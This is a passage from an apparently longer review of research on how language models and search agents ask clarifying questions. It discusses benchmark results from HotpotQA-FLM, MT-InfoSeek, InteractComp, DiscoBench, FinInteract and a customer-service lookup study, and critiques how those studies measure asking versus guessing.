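| Researcher | 68.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 45.3% | 39.1% |
| Program that repeats the original question | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.0% | 11.8% |

Toles and colleagues say that GPT-4o's clarifying questions recover 48% as much missing information as those written by people. This figure seems to compare GPT-4o's exact-match result on all 7,404 questions with a researcher's exact-match result on 400. On the same 400 questions, GPT-4o recovered 55% as much as the researcher by F1 and 61% as much by exact match.

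Even these ratios overstate the quality of GPT-4o's questions. A program that repeats the original question recovers 29.6%, because the replying model tends to pick facts that share words with the question. GPT-4o recovers 17 points more than this program and the researcher recovers 55 more, so measured against this baseline, GPT-4o's questions are worth about 30% as much as the researcher's.

Some of GPT-4o's failures were well-worded questions about something it had already been told. One task asked for the years in office of the president under whom Roger Egeberg was an assistant secretary. GPT-4o had been told that Egeberg served in the Nixon administration, but it asked which president he had served under. The researcher instead asked when Nixon was president.

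A question can obtain the missing fact without improving the answer. Toles and colleagues trained Llama 3 on whichever of its own questions had obtained the deleted fact. The trained model then obtained the fact more often than GPT-4o (189 times against 145) but improved fewer final answers (72 against 80). A fact that wasn't deleted can sometimes contain the same information, and the answering model may fail to use the right fact when it gets it.

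The value of a question depends on the model that uses the reply. When GPT-4o replaced the small model that gave the final answers, recovery from the researcher's questions fell from 84.4% to 62.0%. The facts in the replies helped GPT-4o less, probably because it had already learned much of Wikipedia in training. A small model that knows little is therefore the better choice for giving the final answers if the aim is to measure the quality of the questions.

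The human result comes from one person who helped design the test, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how well people in general would do. The test is also about missing facts, whereas a clarifying question on AmbigQA is about what the user wants. Someone who asks about Egeberg's president may not know when Nixon was in office.

### What the model does with the reply

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) tried to measure answering separately from asking. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about companies' financial tables. Before training, both models almost always answered ambiguous questions immediately. The next table shows the results after training.

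| Result on ambiguous questions | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification | 68% | 71% |
| Correct final answer, among those where it asked | 28% | 18% |
| Correct final answer, overall | 19% | 13% |

Out of every 100 ambiguous questions, Llama failed on 32 because it didn't ask and on another 49 after asking. For Qwen, the figures were 29 and 58. Teaching these models when to ask was the easier part. If they had always asked, and their accuracy after asking had stayed the same, most of their answers would still have been wrong.

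Su and Healey conclude that the main problem is answering after clarification. Their results don't quite establish this, because a model gets credit for choosing to ask even if it asks the wrong question. The simulated user has a recorded clarifying question and its reply. It gives that reply if the model's question means the same as the recorded one, and otherwise says only "irrelevant".

If half of Llama's questions didn't ask for the needed information, and it never answered correctly after an "irrelevant" reply, then it must have answered correctly 56% of the time when it did get the information. Su and Healey acknowledge that a model may ask the wrong question, but they don't report how often this happened. That number would show how much of the failure is due to the questions. The results also come from two small models that were already old in 2026, on a task that often requires calculation,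 so they may not apply to current large models or to questions like those in AmbigQA.

Giving several models the same finished conversation isolates the answering more cleanly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, did this with Twenty Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. They showed different models the same completed sets of questions and replies and had each model name the object. Stronger models named it more often, so the difference could not have come from the questions.

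Judging models by information gain alone can favor the one that wins less often. In games about common animals, places and foods, with Qwen3-30B giving the replies, each question from the open model gpt-oss-20B removed an average of 17.8% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 16.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yet gpt-oss identified the object in only 21% of its games, while Gemini did so in 46%.

### Removing luck

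A model can also do well in an interactive test without asking any questions. In MediQ, a medical test, a model may question a simulated patient before it chooses an answer from a list. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B only the opening information and told it to answer without asking anything. Across three sets of questions, it was right on 58% to 69% of the cases, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full information. Presumably, some of these answers were blind guesses and others were informed guesses about what is usually wrong with such a patient.

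A high final score can make a model's questions look more useful than they were. The recovery formula from HotpotQA-FLM can correct for this by comparing the gain from asking questions with the gain from having all the information. In one of the three sets, Qwen scored 60% with the opening information and 88% with everything. If it scored 74% after asking questions, it would have achieved only half of the possible gain.

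Huang and colleagues built their own test suite, MT-InfoSeek, so that they could tell exactly when a model has enough information. Suppose an animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is always enough to identify it, but no two of these facts are always enough, so the problem has three missing facts. (The researchers call this number *k*, which is unrelated to the *k* used here for a model's knowledge.) A lucky reply can identify the animal sooner, since one with gills must be the shark.

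The logic problems work similarly. The model reads rules such as "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart", along with a few facts about Alice, and has to determine whether she is smart. It may ask about one attribute at a time. A program gives the replies, which are always consistent with the rules but reveal as little as possible. Each problem appears twice, once with "smart" as the right answer and once with "not smart", so a model that always gives the same answer is right exactly half the time.

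For each conversation, the researchers record whether the information the model obtained leaves only one possible answer. This measure, which they call final sufficiency, doesn't depend on the model's answer. The table shows results for problems with three missing facts. The "coin toss" column shows how accurate each model would be if it always answered correctly when it had enough information and otherwise tossed a coin.

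| Model | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Coin toss | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0% | 84.3% | 87.5% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 70.3% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 3.7 |

The calculation comes within four points of the real accuracy for 12 of the 15 models in the study, so guessing explains most of the correct answers that models gave without enough information. Guessing also makes models that are poor at asking questions look much better than they are. For example, Gemini is 30 points behind GPT-5 in accuracy but 55 points behind in obtaining the information it needed.

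Qwen3-30B answered 97.6% of these problems correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle. In conversation, it obtained enough facts only 27.5% of the time.

Qwen3-30B did poorly partly because it stopped asking questions too soon. In another run, the researchers rejected any answer a model gave before it had asked three questions of its own choosing. Qwen3-30B then obtained enough information 53.2% of the time, almost twice as often as before. GPT-5 mini, which already asked more questions, showed no clear improvement. Models also tended to underestimate how much information they were missing. When they were asked how many facts they needed and the correct number was two, they answered too low more than four times as often as too high.

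The prompt told these models that the initial facts were insufficient and that they must ask questions first, which is more encouragement than they would get from a user. Without that reminder, the share of logic problems on which Qwen3-4B obtained enough information fell by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. Huang and colleagues also note that they study missing information, not ambiguity. The question about Alice has one clear meaning, so a model that does well on it could still fail to notice that a question about a singer has two meanings.

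The order of the questions also matters in the medical part of MT-InfoSeek, because the cases follow diagnostic procedures in which one finding determines what to check next. Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient with arm pain. If the hand hurts most, the next question is whether the fingers change colour in the cold, but if the forearm hurts most, a different question follows.

When three findings were missing, GPT-5 mini chose the right recommendation in 82% of the conversations where it obtained all three in the proper order, and in 62% of those where it obtained them in another order. It had the necessary findings in both groups, so the difference may arise because a model that doesn't know the procedure both asks in the wrong order and misinterprets the findings. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the wrong order itself confuses the model, and it fits better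 with another result. When the researchers put the written procedures in the prompt, the two figures rose to 98% and 93%, although only 15 conversations in that run had all the findings in the wrong order.

Testers could easily apply the paired design of the logic problems to AmbigQA, which already lists each question's interpretations. They would run the Gimme Shelter question once with a user who means the record and once with a user who means the tour, and give credit only if the assistant is right both times. An assistant that always answers "Merry Clayton" would then score zero. An assistant that asks the right clarifying question but doesn't know who sang on tour would also score zero, and testers would need a run with the disambiguation oracle to distinguish it from one that asks badly.

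## Search agents and entities that resemble each other

An assistant can search the web to find out who sang Gimme Shelter on tour, but not which performance the user has in mind. Search agents, models that run many searches before they answer, therefore have to judge whether more searching could settle a doubt or only the user can. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes this decision as underexplored for long tasks.

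### A sport that could be baseball

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *InteractComp*, built a test around this decision and first released it in October 2025. It has 210 questions, 139 in English and 71 in Chinese, and each describes something obscure that resembles something famous. Annotators built one of them as follows:

1. They chose a target, the Swiss sport of Hornussen, and a better-known look-alike, baseball.
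2. They listed what the two have in common. In both, the sides alternate between offence and defence, and players take turns to hit a very fast projectile that the other side tries to intercept.
3. They wrote the question from these shared attributes alone, asking which team sport fits.
4. They gave the simulated user the details that fit only Hornussen. Players whip a plastic puck with a long rod, and 18 to 20 defenders block it with wooden boards on a fan-shaped field about 300 metres long.

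Other annotators confirmed that the question and details together had only one answer, and that the first five pages of Google results didn't settle the question. Three models also tried each question without interaction, and the annotators revised any question that at least two of the models answered.

The agent sees only the question. In each of ten rounds, it may search, ask the user a question or answer. The simulated user, GPT-4o, may reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent is prompted not to ask the user to confirm a complete answer, so it may ask "Do the players hit a ball?" but not "Is it Hornussen?"

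The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Question alone | Search only | Ask only | Search and ask | Full details given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 |
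| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |

GPT-5's 13.7% was the best result among 17 models that could both search and ask. Among eight of these models, none did better with both tools than with questions alone, and seven did worse. By the recovery formula from HotpotQA-FLM, asking questions gave GPT-5 29% of the possible improvement when it couldn't search, but only 7% when it could. It used 4.3 of its ten rounds on average, so it had room to ask more. Searching seems to have taken the place of asking, which fits Su and Cardie's finding that retrieved passages made most models less likely to ask.

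Deng and colleagues blame overconfidence, and 70.5% of GPT-5's failures were indeed answers it gave after little interaction. But in 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the model had searched and asked questions and still chose the wrong candidate. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions and ran three searches, all about features such as pucks, sticks and ice. It avoided one look-alike but concluded that the sport was ice hockey, which was another.

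The yes-or-no rule also lowers some scores. When the simulated user could reply in ordinary sentences, GPT-5 scored 25.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 7.6%.

A bigger problem is that the correct answer is always the more obscure member of the pair. An agent that picks the likelier interpretation is bound to fail, so *p*, the chance that its best guess is what the user meant, is close to zero, and asking is nearly always the better choice. Outside the benchmark, most people who describe a game like baseball mean baseball, and someone who knew that the field was 300 metres long would probably mention it. So although InteractComp is a good test of whether an agent can find something out by asking, it is a poor guide to how often an agent should ask.

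### Fifteen months of progress

Deng and colleagues compare their results with BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of difficult search questions that contain all the necessary information. Over 15 months, BrowseComp scores rose from about 10% to 70%, while InteractComp scores stayed between about 6% and 14%. The researchers conclude that developers have improved searching and neglected interaction.

Some of this flatness comes from how they made the test. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 screened the questions, so the annotators removed or rewrote questions that some of the newest models found easy. The other columns of the table show clear progress. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, accuracy rose from 7.6% to 25.2% with questions alone and from 40.9% to 67.9% with full details. Even with both tools, GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o. Progress on ambiguous questions was much slower than on BrowseComp,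 but Deng and colleagues overstate this when they say it "stagnated".

### Ambiguity in the middle of a search

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) object that some InteractComp questions depend more on a model's memory than on searching. The full-details column supports this objection, because models had only one round in that setting, so they could not search before answering. The researchers' own test, DiscoBench (June 2026), has 211 tasks, mainly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points in total. Each task is a chain of checkpoints that the agent must pass in order.

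One task begins with an award-winning game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games, which could be either My Time at Portia or My Time at Sandrock. If the agent asks which one, the simulated user answers that the game won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards, which points to Sandrock. The agent must then find the publisher of Sandrock's predecessor, pick out one of that publisher's three award-winning games and look up a date in its history. An agent that starts with the wrong game may get no sign of its mistake, because the later searches still return plausible results.

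Other checkpoints leave open which version or ranking the user means. In 27% of the ambiguous points, the user has instead made a factual error, such as using a nonexistent nickname for the Netherlands. AmbigQA's definition of ambiguity excludes these cases, since the question has no right answer until the user corrects it.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash plays the user and judges each checkpoint. Tao and colleagues ran the agents once with a neutral prompt and once with a warning that the question might be ambiguous. They report separate scores for noticing ambiguity and for asking well:

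- Noticing is an F1 score that rewards an agent for asking about the right thing at ambiguous checkpoints and for not asking elsewhere.
- Right question is the share of checkpoints where the agent asked and its question addressed the ambiguity.
- Progress is the share of those same checkpoints where the agent asked the right question and then passed.

All the columns below are percentages except the last, and all but the second come from the neutral prompt.

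| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, warned | Noticing | Right question | Progress | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 93.8 | 89.2 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 53.1 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5 | 38.9 | 48.6 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 90.1 | 83.8 | 0.54 |
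| GLM-5.1 | 28.4 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 91.7 | 86.2 | 0.49 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 24.2 | 28.4 | 47.2 | 91.1 | 75.0 | 0.60 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1 | 24.2 | 40.0 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 39.6 | 78.6 | 60.7 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 12.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | – | 45.1 | 87.5 | 76.0 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.4 comes last because usage-policy filters blocked it on 37 tasks, so its figures aren't comparable with the rest. The tasks do require searching, as Doubao's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 2.4% without the search tool. Ambiguity also accounts for much of the difficulty. Five models gained 27 to 40 points when it was removed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 81.0%.

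Tao and colleagues conclude that noticing ambiguity and asking good questions are distinct abilities. They point to Qwen, which asked the best questions but averaged only 0.07 per task. That is only about 15 questions in the whole test, though, and perhaps Qwen asked them only where the ambiguity was blatant. MiniMax is better evidence because it asked nearly nine times as often as Qwen, yet only 61% of its attempts led to progress. A common mistake is to ask about a useless topic. In the test with Baidu searches, Huang and colleagues found that models were biased towards asking about the user's region, a question the simulated user often couldn't answer.

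The noticing score also measures behaviour, not awareness. An agent that sees both Pathea games, says nothing and picks one gets the same score as an agent that never finds the second. More reasoning raised this kind of score for Doubao, which caught 47.3% of ambiguous checkpoints at high reasoning effort, up from 37.2% at medium. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test, however, GPT-5.4 mini asked less with more reasoning.

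### Searching more, guessing and asking

Tao and colleagues next looked at 146 ambiguous checkpoints that nine of the models had all reached, and sorted the runs by what the agent did. Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time. Agents that guessed passed 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% after more than three. Each of the three patterns made up roughly a third of the runs.

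The agents chose where to ask, so the 93.4% and the 56.5% may come from different sorts of problem, and the gap between them can't be attributed to asking alone. All nine models faced the same checkpoints, so they can be compared with one another, but any one model may have asked at one kind of checkpoint and guessed at another. If a search for a country's nickname finds nothing, the agent has good reason to ask, and the user's correction makes the rest easy. If a search finds one suitable game but lists the other far down the results, the agent may not think to ask, and its guess has a fair chance of being right.

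The 4.6-point gap between heavy searching and quick guessing is the weakest part of the result. It is based on about 460 and 410 runs, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Agents presumably also search longer on harder checkpoints, so their pass rate could be lower even if every additional search helped. The figures suggest that more searching is no substitute for asking, but they don't establish that it is worse than guessing.

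The warning prompt is a fairer test, since the experimenters applied it to every task. Across ten models, it raised the average number of questions per task from 0.55 to 1.05. If each additional question improved the chance of passing a checkpoint by 40 percentage points, about the size of the observed gap, agents would pass 0.2 more checkpoints per task. The share of checkpoints passed rose by 7.5 points, or 0.3 of a checkpoint in a task with four. An effect of that size is therefore plausible, though the warning may also have made agents more careful in other ways. The share of correct final answers rose less, from 28.6% to 33.7%, because a single error in a chain is enough to make the final answer wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions after the warning but got slightly fewer final answers right.

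On a sample of 50 InteractComp questions, Deng and colleagues refused to accept an answer until the agent had asked a minimum number of clarifying questions, which ranged from two to ten. The table shows averages across their runs.

| Model | Accuracy, free to choose (three runs) | Accuracy, forced to ask (five runs) | Best forced run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 31.2% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.3% | 20.8% | 24% |
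| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 13.6% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.7% | 3.6% | 6% |

Here the agents couldn't pick the easy cases, but asking still helped three of the four. The average gains were 8 to 15 points, far below the gap of about 40 in DiscoBench. Some of the difference is due to the replies, because a good question in DiscoBench gets a clue written to resolve the ambiguity, while one in InteractComp gets a yes or a no. GPT-4o mini asked the most questions and gained nothing. By Deng and colleagues' measure, 21.5% of its questions were useful when asking was optional, compared with 38.1% of GPT-5's. Some forced runs averaged more questions than ten rounds would allow, so those agents probably had extra rounds as well.

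Forcing models to ask questions can also lower their accuracy. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, applied the InteractComp method to 173 questions about company accounts, such as whether Meta's "operating income" means the whole company's or one division's. GPT-5 got 20.2% right when it was free to ask, 1.5% when it had to ask four questions and 95.4% when it was told which figure the user wanted. Wang and colleagues suspect that models lose track in long conversations. The 1.5% figure deserves some caution because no whole number out of 173 gives that percentage, so the forced run probably covered fewer questions.

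A cleaner experiment would compare asking and not asking at the same moment. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to train a small model on tasks such as travel planning. The agent is restarted several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs it asks a particular question first, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average results, so a question has no value if the agent would have succeeded without it. Using the same procedure at DiscoBench's 146 checkpoints would separate the effect of asking from the choice of where to ask.

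### Newer models and hidden look-alikes

The DiscoBench scores date from the first half of 2026, and the InteractComp scores are older. FinInteract, from September 2026, includes small pilot runs with later models, apparently on 50 questions each. GPT-5.6 scored 36% with search alone and 30% when it could also ask, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% and 44%, and Kimi K3 scored 38% and 34%. These drops amount to three questions at most, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 6% to 30%, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance.

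Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. Their agents face a similar problem when they look up records rather than search the web. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match the name. Across 16 tasks of this kind, the researchers varied what the lookup returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead.

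| What the lookup returns | 36 earlier agents | The three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the lookup returned a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and never went ahead with the cancellation. This is a great improvement on the earlier agents, but the models may be less careful with trivia, because a wrong answer about a sport does less harm than a wrong cancellation.

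The agents still went ahead almost every time when the lookup hid the second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that even a more capable agent can't avoid this. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one match or two, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks the user. Web search results can also hide an alternative. InteractComp agents see only the top five results of each search, and if all five are about baseball, they contain no sign that Hornussen exists. Unlike the agent with the reservation, a web agent can reword its search, but it needs a reason to try different words.

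Better tools can give agents a reason to ask. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to τ-bench, the customer-service test. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the lookup require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. Agents then had to ask for the street, and when users knew it, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.
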